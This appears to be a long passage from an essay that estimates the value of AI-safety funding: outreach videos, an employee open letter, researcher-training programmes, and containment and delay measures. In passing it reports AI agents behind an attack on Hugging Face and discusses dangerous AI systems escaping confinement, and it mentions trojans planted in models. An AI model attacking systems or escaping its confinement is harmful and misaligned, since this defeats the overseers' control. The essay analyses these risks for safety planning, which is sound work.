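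Advertising prices offer some outside evidence on how a video's value depends on its length. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, so four times the length brought in less than twice the money. He also said that short clips earn 10 to 100 times less per view than long videos. Both sides can use his figures, but advertisers are paying for customers, so their prices may not reflect how likely viewers are to write to Congress.

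Dickens then ranked the channels again by views per dollar. Trazzi's clips came first with 217, and the next channel had 36. When Dickens ranked the channels by the geometric mean of views and minutes, the clips fell to fifth. The study therefore doesn't show whether short clips are better value than long films, because the ranking depends on how viewing is measured.

Some of its findings hold up better. By every method, AI Species and AI in Context (the channel run by 80,000 Hours) rank near the top, while Rational Animations, which had spent $4.4 million, more than all the others together, ranks near the bottom. Successful videos also get more viewing time per dollar than advertising does, with or without weights.

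### From watching to believing

None of this shows that anyone changed their mind. A commenter called lilly compared QAVMs to the number of bed nets a malaria charity hands out, rather than the number of malaria cases it prevents. The charity can use the number of nets as a measure because trials have shown what a net does, but nobody has run equivalent trials for a minute of video.

80,000 Hours thinks an hour spent watching its films could be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. On that range, its first film cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of each hour of reading. The organisation considers even $33 reasonable compared with its other programmes. It also says it has no good data on whether the films change anyone's behaviour.

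*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides some evidence on how awareness-raising affects belief. Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI threatens extinction, and Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

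Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median answer rose one bracket, from 40–60 to 60–80 percent, which overstates the effect. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate, nobody lowered it, and the mean went up by 12 points. Among ten self-described experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it. If this pattern is general, the foundation should pay to reach people who have never heard the argument, and minutes of listening may overstate the value of a podcast with a loyal audience.

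A careful funder might give this study little weight. The audience had chosen to attend an event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 percent of them already agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree with him, and the speaker helped to write the study. The most important limitation is that the second survey took place the same evening, so it can't show whether the change lasted a week.

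Otto, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in newspapers and magazines, made a bolder claim in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's study. He reported that 22 percent of the people his group surveyed changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and that the change persisted. He estimated that the group had converted 1.8 million people in total and generated 254 minutes of reading per dollar spent.

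These figures imply an implausibly low cost per person persuaded. Otto assumes that people spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one, so the 254 minutes a dollar buys represent between 124 and 267 readers. If 22 percent of them change their minds, a dollar changes the minds of between 27 and 59 people, and $10 million would change the minds of at least 270 million, roughly the adult population of the United States. Otto himself says that his view counts may be too high, since they rest mostly on circulation, and many people who buy a newspaper never open the article. The conversion rate describes people who took a survey after exposure to the article, so applying it to everyone who bought the paper will overstate the total.

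### From believing to acting

The best-documented action viewers take is emailing their representatives. A channel called Siliconversations made a video solely to get viewers to do this about AI. According to Trazzi, about 80,000 views led to 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. A collaboration between the campaign group ControlAI and the much larger channel Rational Animations got far more views but led to fewer emails. Trazzi attributes the difference to the Siliconversations video asking for the email from start to finish. Ranking the videos by minutes watched would not capture this difference.

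It is harder to estimate what 2,000 emails are worth, but a funder can turn this into a question that people who know legislatures could debate. Suppose, using invented figures, that the video cost $10,000, the funder's best alternative lowers the risk at $10 million per basis point, and the law would lower it by 100 basis points. To match the alternative, the video has to lower the risk by a thousandth of a basis point, so the emails have to raise the law's chance of passing by one in 100,000. The emails might not achieve even this small increase, because legislators may notice the first 2,000 emails on a subject but not the next 2,000, and emails about a law that was never going to pass achieve nothing.

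Careers are rarer than emails but may matter more. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. At a cost of $1 million, that is about $333,000 per career, and any others he hasn't heard about would lower that figure. The videos made less difference if those three would have found the field anyway.

Protests are harder to evaluate than videos. Most people learn of a march from the news, and the marchers already agree with the cause, so a head count is weak evidence of persuasion. Researchers would need marches whose size varied for reasons unrelated to local opinion, and rain might provide that variation. They could compare later votes in towns where rain kept people at home with votes in similar towns that stayed dry. A few marches in a few capitals would be too small a sample for this.

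A funder can still work backwards from a price, as with the emails. If a protest group costs $1 million a year and the other inputs stay the same, it has to raise the chance of the law by a tenth of a percentage point to be worth funding. If the law would lower the risk by only 10 basis points, the group has to raise the chance by a full percentage point. These are net increases, since a march can also harden opposition. A tenth of a point is far too small to detect in legislative records, so the funder would be relying on judgement about the politics as well as about AI.

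### Who can take credit for a letter?

When a campaign seems to succeed, the problem is working out how much credit it deserves. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. It doesn't ask anybody to slow down yet. A copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They include 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A day later there were 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement, according to the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

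People who had spent years warning about AI could reasonably see this as a victory, but there are several other explanations, and more than one could be true.

One is the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had traced to its own agents only the week before. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Another is Anthropic's argument, in research published in June, that AI was speeding up its own development and that the world had no tools to control its pace. Commercial interest may have helped too. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want rules that bind everyone.

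Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. thezvi gives much of the credit to the drafting, which let people sign if they wanted the option of slowing down, whether or not they thought it should be used. In an interview with Nolan, the AI researcher David Krueger guessed that many signatories were motivated by "just a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to." Some of that unease may well have come from a video or a book years earlier, and the signatories might not know which.

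The letter's effects are also different from what it revealed. After it appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, revised his probabilities for how the future will go and became more hopeful. thezvi reads this as a response partly to what the letter might achieve and partly to learning that such a letter was possible. Only the first part belongs in an estimate of what the organisers accomplished. If the employees had held these views all along, forecasters learned something new from the letter, but it didn't change those employees' minds. It might still change other people's, for example by showing nervous colleagues or legislators that they aren't alone. By one count that thezvi quotes, about 4 percent of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed by the first evening, though the share among senior researchers was probably much higher.

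If Washington goes on to build tools for pacing AI, the letter will again be one possible cause among several. Nolan reports that the Trump administration had already spent two months restricting the release of frontier models when the letter came out.

An invented example shows how much the method of giving credit matters. Suppose 100 people would have signed something similar with neither the breach nor the organisers, 300 with the breach alone, 400 with the organisers alone, and 1,200 with both. The organisers added 900 signatures to what the breach would have produced alone, and the breach added 800 to what the organisers would have produced alone. These contributions sum to 1,700, although the total rose by only 1,100. Shapley values avoid this double counting and give 600 to the organisers and 500 to the breach.

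A funder deciding at the start of the year would need another figure, because nobody knew then that there would be a breach. If the chance of one was 20 percent, the organisers could expect to add 0.2 × 900 + 0.8 × 300 = 420 signatures. Anyone who credits them with 900 signatures based on July will expect more than twice as much from the next grant as it is likely to deliver, unless there is another accident.

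## What are research organisations and researcher training worth?

A foundation that gives its $10 million to researchers needs them to find something useful and needs the companies that build the strongest systems to use it, but it doesn't have to persuade the public. Some analysts have tried to judge whole organisations by their track records. Others have counted the research that a dollar buys, and a few have guessed how that research affects the risk.

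### Judging organisations by their records

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell assessed the Singularity Institute, where Anna Salamon worked when she made her estimate, and disputed the claim that it was among the best places to donate. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, answered in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012).

Part of the dispute was about what counts as evidence. Karnofsky held that if the institute is judged by a broad mission, its supporters must do more to show that it is impressive. The main evidence he found in their answers was a list by Muehlhauser: a series of essays on rational thinking, a Harry Potter story that had caught the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists, and the Singularity Summit, a conference where the institute had met later contributors. All three are ways of finding and persuading people, and none is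 evidence about the quality of the institute's research. One reader, writing after a theft from the institute, had looked for an outside audit of its accounts and found none.

When readers questioned the institute's salaries, Muehlhauser calculated that he cost $15.38 an hour ($48,000 a year for 60 hours a week) and argued that the institute could hardly spend money better. One reader replied that the institute could hire two and a half times as many people at 40 percent of the salary. Muehlhauser thought the institute would lose working hours if it paid less, since he would have to spend three hours on buses to see the eye doctor instead of taking a taxi. Neither side could say how much an hour of the institute's work achieved.

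Nuño Sempere (the NunoSempere cited on funding thresholds) made a more systematic attempt in 2021. His *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* covers a dozen groups that aim to improve the very long-term future, not all of them concerned with AI. For each, he listed the questions he would need to answer to make a numerical estimate, then gave tentative answers. He had hoped to produce something like GiveWell's comparisons of health charities, though far more uncertain, but he did not quantify the remaining uncertainties for each organisation or convert the results to a common unit.

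The second step is hard. Sempere considered counting research projects adjusted for quality, but equally good projects in different fields may do very different amounts of good. He also mentions the "microtopia", a millionth of the value of an ideal future, and a comparison with the good done by Open Philanthropy's last dollar. With a common unit, even very rough estimates would be useful. In his example, one organisation produces between 1 and 1,000,000 units of good, and another produces between 0.01 and 1,000 for the same money. He would fund the first even though the ranges overlap.

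In his evaluation of LessWrong, a discussion site that publishes a good deal of AI safety research, he treated 100 votes on posts as equal to two weeks of a researcher's time. By that measure, the 40,000 votes of 2020 represent about 17 years of research, and the site had a staff of about six. But many of the posts might have appeared elsewhere without the site, and he had no estimate of how many.

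The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters plans food supplies for events like a nuclear war. Its existing model gave roughly 95 percent confidence that the next dollar would do more good at the Alliance than in AI safety. Sempere put his own inputs into a model of the same kind and got 50 percent.

When Sempere could not judge an organisation's work, he relied on its reputation. He partly trusted the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, because Open Philanthropy had given it $55 million and then another $8 million. He judged Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute by its status, which he called a lagging indicator. A foundation that followed these two judgements would largely be following other funders, who may also have been following other funders. Sempere warned against basing real decisions on the evaluations, and he counted significant errors in at least three of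 the ten items in one of his earlier reviews.

### Counting research years

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published models of programmes that recruit or train safety researchers, including several of its own. The models used a unit that Sempere's evaluations lacked, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work (2,000 hours) by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The work is done now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

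The models convert all other research into this unit. A professor counts as ten scientists and a PhD student or engineer as a tenth of one. Research on trojans, hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in a model, counts ten times as much as adversarial robustness, and work that the Center considers of limited relevance to safety counts as zero. As *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) sets out, the QARYs from one participant are

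*s* × *a* × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>60</sup> *h*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × *d*(*t*) × *q*(*t*) d*t*

where *s* is the weight for the type of researcher and *a* the weight for ability. Inside the integral, which runs over 60 years, *h* is the share of a full working year spent on research, *r* the relevance of the subject, *p* productivity compared with the person's peak, *d* the discount for later work, and *q* the probability that the person is still in AI research. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

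In the simplest example, a programme has ten undergraduates and a budget of $200,000. Each student has a 2 percent chance of becoming a scientist, and those who do would do research for 58 years, starting two years from now. The programme leads them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. If nothing else changes their output, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The ten together add 11.6, or 58 per million dollars.

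Real programmes need more adjustments. The Center pays stipends to undergraduates who help with safety research, and with actual costs and numbers of students these start at 560 QARYs per million dollars. Better estimates of the students' career prospects raise the figure to 2,600, and weights for ability and relevance raise it to 18,000. Allowing for productivity, people who leave the field and the lower value of later research then brings it down to 340. The final results for all the programmes are:

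| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days and a scholarship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| *For comparison: funding a PhD student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *For comparison: funding a talented scientist for one year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
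| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of about 6,000. The Center placed its own summer course second to last, so it did not simply favour its own work. But it set the relevance weights by its own view of which research matters, and it guessed many of the inputs for the Atlas Fellowship because the organisers were too busy to help.

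The social event ranks first mainly because it cost only about $15 per person. A reader who went through the code found that the average attendee gained about half a research year, and thought this surprising for a social. It is more surprising because the Center's attendance figure was an estimate of how many people stayed longer than five minutes. In the model, the event nudged each of them towards slightly more relevant research for years afterwards, and professors, who have a weight of ten, were well represented.

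Even if the figure is right, it is of little use to the foundation, because spending $10 million at that rate would take more than 1,900 such events. The workshop better shows the effect of additional funding. The Center estimated that cutting $75,000 in prizes would reduce the workshop's cost to $35,000 and still add 250 QARYs. The last $75,000 therefore adds only 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per million dollars, less than half the workshop's average of 3,300.

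Readers also objected to the two comparison rows. One could not see how one year of a scientist's time could amount to 84 years of research. The modellers had assumed that the scientist is ten times as able as the average, and that the grant moves them from irrelevant work to trojans, which have a relevance of ten. Multiplying the two gives 100 QARYs, and small deductions for time and productivity reduce this to 84. For the PhD student, they multiplied the same 100 by 0.5 for productivity, 0.1 for being a student, 5 for the number of years and about 0.5 for the delay. This gives 12.5, and more exact inputs bring it below 9. The reader still did not understand why one comparison lasted one year and the other five. Another reader, who found every ability setting in the code equal to one, asked where the tenfold ability came from.

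Whether training is better value than hiring depends on how able the hired scientist is. Paying a talented scientist yields 170 QARYs per million dollars, which looks slightly better than funding the student group. If the foundation can only find scientists of average ability, the same grant yields 17 QARYs per million dollars, and the student group is eight times as good. A foundation should therefore lean towards direct grants if it has a record of spotting exceptional people, and otherwise towards training.

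Relevance is an even larger source of disagreement. The Center's modellers acknowledge that a programme's estimated benefit could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of relevance. They asked organisers how participants' research had changed, which they admit isn't a robust method. They recommend comparing participants' publications before and after a programme with those of similar people who didn't take part. This would show whether people changed subject, but not whether the new subject matters more.

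### Research now or research later

Most of what a student programme produces comes years after the grant. To account for this delay, the models use a research discount rate, the proportion of its value that research loses for each year it starts later. At a rate of *r*, a research year that begins *t* years from now is worth (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> times as much as one that begins today.

The Center uses a discount rate of 20 percent, which makes research worth 20 percent less with each year of delay. Someone now in the middle of an undergraduate degree might finish a PhD in about eight years. Since 0.8<sup>8</sup> is 0.168, it would take about 6 research years at that point to match one today. Someone else might use a rate of minus 20 percent, believing that research becomes 20 percent more valuable with each year of waiting. Since 1.2<sup>8</sup> is 4.3, one research year today would then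 equal only about 0.23 of a research year in eight years' time. The two rates lead to values for the new graduate's work, relative to research done now, that differ by a factor of about 26.

The Center's case for a positive rate is that research fields often grow exponentially at first, so people who arrive early influence everyone who comes later. If work on reading the internals of AI models had begun a year earlier, that field might have 20 percent more researchers today. The Center thinks even 30 percent is plausible, and shorter timelines for advanced AI would push the rate up. The case for a negative rate is that the most useful safety work may need stronger models or better concepts than researchers have now.

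The choice of rate changes the ranking. At very low rates, undergraduate stipends overtake every other programme, including the conference social. Among the four student programmes, the student group ranks joint last at very low rates and first at very high ones, because some of its members are PhD students who will soon be doing research. The three conference programmes keep the same order at every rate, since they all affect research that starts immediately. A foundation that can't settle on a rate can still compare programmes that produce research at about the same time.

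### From research to risk

QARYs exclude the work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, so the foundation can't use them to compare a research group with a campaign or a treaty. To make that comparison, it needs to know how much a year of research lowers the risk.

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, had to fill this gap to make a career choice. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was deciding between safety research and starting a business to give the profits away, and built a calculator to compare them. It assumes that each doubling of all the safety research ever done cuts the risk by 5 percent of itself:

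risk after = risk before × 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of doublings

The form of the rule comes from forum comments on an earlier career estimate, where somebody suggested 5 to 10 percent. Nobody has measured it. Hazem writes that the whole field of about 1,100 researchers might be lowering the risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points, depending almost entirely on that one assumption. A 3-point reduction is also possible only if the risk starts at 3 percent or more, which is at least four times the calculator's default of 0.75 percent.

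With a few more inputs, the rule gives a price per basis point of risk reduction. Hazem puts the field's total at roughly 15,000 researcher-years, adjusted for quality. Suppose the risk is 10 percent and a researcher-year costs $200,000 (both figures are invented). The foundation's $10 million then buys 50 researcher-years and lowers the risk by about a quarter of a basis point, which is $40 million per basis point. If a doubling cuts the risk by 10 percent instead of 5, the price is about $20 million. If a doubling cuts it by only half a percent, the price is about $400 million, and no existing evidence rules out an effect that small.

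If each doubling of researcher-years cuts the risk by 5 percent, then growing from one researcher-year to two cuts it by the same proportion as growing from 7,500 to 15,000. A field that grows from one to 15,000 doubles almost 14 times, which cuts the risk by about half. Anyone who accepts the rule has to believe that safety research has this effect, or explain at what size the rule starts to apply.

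The calculator assumes that a researcher's career ends when artificial general intelligence arrives, around 2033 by default, so a student who graduates in 2029 has about 3.6 working years. Hazem counts the first two at 0.3 of an average researcher's output and the rest at 0.7, for a total of 1.7 researcher-years. The calculator then keeps only 30 percent of that, because somebody else might have done the job nearly as well, so the whole career adds about half a researcher-year. The 30 percent is a judgement, though Hazem found one sign that the field is short of people who are ready to do the work. Applications to MATS, a large training programme, grow 1.8-fold each year, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold.

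Hazem concluded that safety research was worth as much as giving an average of $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities. He counted about 90 billion present and future people, so the figure is relevant to choosing between causes, but not between research and a campaign. Michael Dickens, commenting on the calculator, thought its main omission was the possibility that safety research does harm, for example by speeding up AI.

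In May 2026 a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the 0.75 percent risk Hazem had attributed to the group was not its figure. Its 2022 estimate was 25 percent. Hazem could not say where the lower number came from, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now stands by the article only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The benefit of the research is proportional to the risk, so using 25 percent would raise its value about 33-fold. Most arguments about the calculator's other inputs would change the result less, but a funder comparing two research projects could ignore this correction.

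### What would a whole country pay?

Economists have approached the same gap by asking what reducing the risk is worth. Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of American GDP per person (about $85,000), though Jones gives the figure as 5 percent. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, although he doubts that anyone chose that amount because it was the best one.

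The 5 percent is the value of removing the whole risk. How much to spend depends on how much of the risk the money removes. Jones assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that share, lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption.

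| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending can remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| The risk starts at 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |

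More effective spending can lower the best budget, as the third row shows, because less money does the job. Very ineffective spending lowers it to nothing. Jones derives an approximate test for this, in which spending is worthwhile only if

(fraction removed by a year's GDP) × (years available) × (value of the removable risk, in years of GDP) > 1

At the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending is five times less effective, the product falls to 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. This is because the first dollar does the most good in Jones's model, so if that dollar isn't worth spending, no other is. When he varied all the inputs at random, the average budget was 8.1 percent of GDP, including the runs that called for no spending.

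*The Economics of p(doom)* models a planner who would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even using the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimates of it. But the planner is choosing between a risky future and one where the payment guarantees a good outcome. No available intervention offers that guarantee, so the figure doesn't show how much a funder should pay for research that might fail.

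Jones's baseline and the doubling rule both describe how money affects risk, so they can be compared. In a talk in August 2025, Jones equated a third of 1 percent of GDP with $100 billion, which puts a year's GDP at $30 trillion. Suppose that a full year's GDP pays for research at the invented $200,000 per researcher-year. Starting from a 1 percent risk, the reduction is 49 basis points under the doubling rule and 25 under Jones's baseline. These results are close, given that people made up the numbers behind them independently.

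The doubling rule and Jones's curve give very different estimates for the first few million dollars of spending. At a 1 percent risk, the first basis point of risk reduction costs about $400 million under the doubling rule and almost $900 billion under Jones's curve, about 2,000 times as much. The doubling rule makes early research enormously productive, while Jones's formula spreads the benefit much more evenly over the spending. Jones was thinking about national budgets, for which the shape of the curve near zero matters less. For a foundation with $10 million, only the start of the curve matters, and that is where the two assumptions disagree most.

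In the same talk, Jones said that $100 billion of spending was easy to justify. According to Gilson, Jones also says he can't give the exact right number. The work supports the claim that societies should pay a great deal for effective safety research, but it assumes that the research is effective.

### When AI systems do the research

So far, paying for research has meant paying for people's time. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research) mitigated all ten target failures. If results like this hold up more widely, the money for some safety research will go to computing power instead of salaries.

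Suppose the cost of a researcher-year falls from $200,000 to $20,000 (invented figures). Under the doubling rule, the price of a basis point falls from $40 million to $4 million, and the foundation's $10 million buys 2.5 basis points, ten times as much as before. But AI companies can buy cheap research too. If they expand the total from 15,000 to 150,000 researcher-years, another basis point costs about $48 million even at the lower price, because a doubling now takes ten times as much work. At the old salary, human researchers cost about $480 million per basis point, unless they do something the machines can't. Cheap research therefore mainly benefits those who buy it early, and a programme whose students finish their PhDs in 2034 looks like a worse investment than it did in 2023.

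Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger AI and making it safe. At full speed, safety gets 5 percent of the computing power, and the chance of catastrophe over 18 months is 75 percent. Moving more computing power from customers to safety lowers that chance to 51 percent, but customers lose about two months of services. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Gan describes these figures as a scenario built from judgements about risk, so they are another assumption about effectiveness, not a measurement of it. In the model, spending early is better because safety knowledge protects against every later danger, which is a separate argument for a positive research discount rate.

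A foundation with $10 million may do better to fund the parts of research that remain scarce, probably including checking, than to buy computing power, because that sum won't buy 5 percent of a leading company's supply. If people still have to do a tenth of the work on each project (an invented share), the cost can't fall more than tenfold, even if the automated work is free. The ten failures in Anthropic's study were also known targets in existing models. Somebody still has to decide which failures to look for next and whether a fix will hold in a stronger system.

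The 0.75 percent figure in Hazem's calculator is a small example of what happens when sources aren't checked. Hazem had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find sources, and probably did not verify that one. The figure stood for almost six weeks before a member of the group that had supposedly produced it caught the error. Gan also used Claude, to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and reports having checked all of its output.

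## What are containment and slower development worth?

Safety research has to produce something useful before dangerous systems arrive. Containment restricts the systems or delays their arrival, through measures that require very different sacrifices. Confinement lets developers build a system but limits what it can reach. A cap forbids building systems above a certain power. A slowdown or pause lets developers build the same systems later.

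Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes two sources of danger that these measures affect differently. State hazard comes from running a model of a given strength, so it builds up every month the model is in use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far developers advance, not on how fast. Containment mainly reduces state hazard. A cap removes both hazards for systems above its limit, along with any benefits those systems would have brought. A slowdown by itself leaves step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard, so it lowers the risk only if people use the time to make AI safer.

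### Confinement

An estimate for confinement is a product:

reduction in risk = (chance that developers use it) × (chance that it holds) × (chance that holding matters)

Confinement prevents a catastrophe if it is used, it holds, and the system would otherwise have caused a catastrophe that nothing else would have stopped. With invented probabilities of 60, 70 and 5 percent for these three conditions, confinement lowers the risk by 2.1 percentage points. A grant that raised the chance of use from 60 to 70 percent would lower the risk by another 0.35 points, while one that raised the chance of holding from 70 to 80 percent would lower it by another 0.3. If the two grants cost the same, the foundation should fund wider use.

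After the incidents of 2026, analysts cannot treat the second factor, the chance that confinement holds, as certain. They can also easily overestimate it, because the systems that most need confinement are the ones best able to escape. Suppose confinement holds for 95 percent of all systems but only 30 percent of the dangerous ones. An analyst who uses the overall rate gets 285 basis points instead of the correct 90. Analysts can similarly overestimate the chance that confinement is used if the developers who skip it are the ones whose systems most need it.

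Confinement also has to last. If it has a 1 percent chance of failing each month, it has a 55 percent chance of lasting five years. If five developers each confine a system with the same monthly risk, the chance that all five systems stay confined for one year is also 55 percent.

Confining a system gives up fairly little, since developers can still study it and sell some of its work. But every useful connection they give it weakens the confinement. And if a company releases the system unchanged a year later, the third factor is close to zero, because confinement has only postponed the damage.

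### Caps

A permanent cap, such as a ban on training above a certain size that nobody ever lifts, has to be compared with building the forbidden systems at some point. Bostrom's figure of 97 percent, the risk below which launching very capable AI raises the life expectancy of people now alive, comes from a general formula:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (life expectancy without AI ÷ life expectancy with AI)

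If people had 40 more years to live without AI medicine and 60 with it, instead of Bostrom's 1,400, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. Someone who doubts that AI will defeat ageing would therefore expect to lose much less from a permanent cap.

Few people want a cap to last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building AI above the cap after a very long delay. An analyst can value a cap that people later lift as a long delay.

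Regulators can also cap the risk instead of the size of the system. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. Three companies that stayed at this limit for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42 percent. Gan points out that rules fixing how much computing power goes to research also fix the dates of progress, while the risk depends on how well safety research goes. A limit on risk leaves the dates uncertain instead, and the delay can become very long. It also relies on assessors' estimates of a probability, which nobody can check, whereas inspectors can verify a limit on computing power by counting chips.

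### When does a delay pay?

Suppose a delay lasts *T* years and each year of it costs *k*, in the same units as the value at stake *V*. The delay does more good than harm if

(*P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>) × *V* > *k* × *T*

Dividing both sides by *V* × *T* shows that the average reduction in risk per year of delay has to exceed *k* / *V*.

This estimate counts only people now alive and keeps the earlier invented assumption that AI medicine would prevent half of all deaths. A year of delay then means 31 million more deaths in a population of 8 billion, so it has to lower the risk by about 39 basis points to be worthwhile. If the risk starts at 5 percent and each year of waiting removes a tenth of what is left (also invented figures), the first year removes 50 basis points, the second 45, the third 40.5 and the fourth only 36. The best delay is therefore three years. A six-year delay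 is still slightly better than none, but a seven-year delay is worse than none.

If 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are also at stake, a year of delay has to reduce risk by only about 0.00003 basis points to be worthwhile. On the same assumptions, waiting remains worthwhile for 136 years.

That figure assumes that nothing else can destroy humanity in the meantime. Suppose nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, and that advanced AI would end them. Each year of waiting then reduces the expected value of the future by about a thousandth. Both sides of the comparison now depend on the value of the future, so it nearly cancels out.

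| Who counts | Best delay if there are no other dangers | Best delay if other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk each year |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 3 years | 1 year |
| People now alive and 10<sup>16</sup> future lives | 136 years | 16 years |

Counting future generations makes the best delay much longer in both columns. But once other dangers are included, the best delay no longer depends on whether the future holds 10<sup>16</sup> lives or 10<sup>52</sup>. Bostrom summarises a similar rule that Binder found in 2021, which says it is best to stop waiting when the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the yearly background risk. Funders who care about the far future but disagree about delay may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous the world would be without advanced AI.

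### Is faster growth worth the risk?

Longer lives and economic growth are both reasons to hurry. Jones weighed growth against extinction in an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In Bostrom's summary, a planner who wants the greatest total welfare chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

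A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 8 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. When the planner switches it off, the risk ends and consumption stops growing. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than 8 times what they consume in that year. Suppose they initially value it at 5 times their consumption.

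If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the planner runs the AI for 37.5 years and accepts a 31 percent chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops the AI after 5 years and accepts a 5 percent chance. In the second case, people soon have most of the welfare that consumption can give them, so further growth doesn't justify the added risk of extinction.

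The planner accepts much more risk if the AI also lowers mortality. Richer people get less from extra goods, but they still value extra years of life. Bostrom's acceptable risks are so high because he counts mainly years of life.

### How long to wait, and when

Bostrom also works out the best delay for people now alive. If the initial risk is low, they should launch at once, unless safety work is making exceptionally fast progress. At higher risks they should wait, though usually for less than ten years. The wait is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because fast progress soon lowers the risk and slow progress leaves little to gain by waiting. People who are averse to gambling with their lives should wait longer than those who only want to maximize their expected years of life.

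Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself instead of its weaker predecessors. He advises developing the system quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In several of his cases, it is worth speeding up development to reach that pause sooner. He adds that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

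Gan's model of a company dividing its computing power, described above in the discussion of safety research, usually favours stopping early. The model's 18-month period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top experts at virtually all mental work. Gan took the model's 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Surveys of AI researchers give much lower medians, of 5 to 10 percent.

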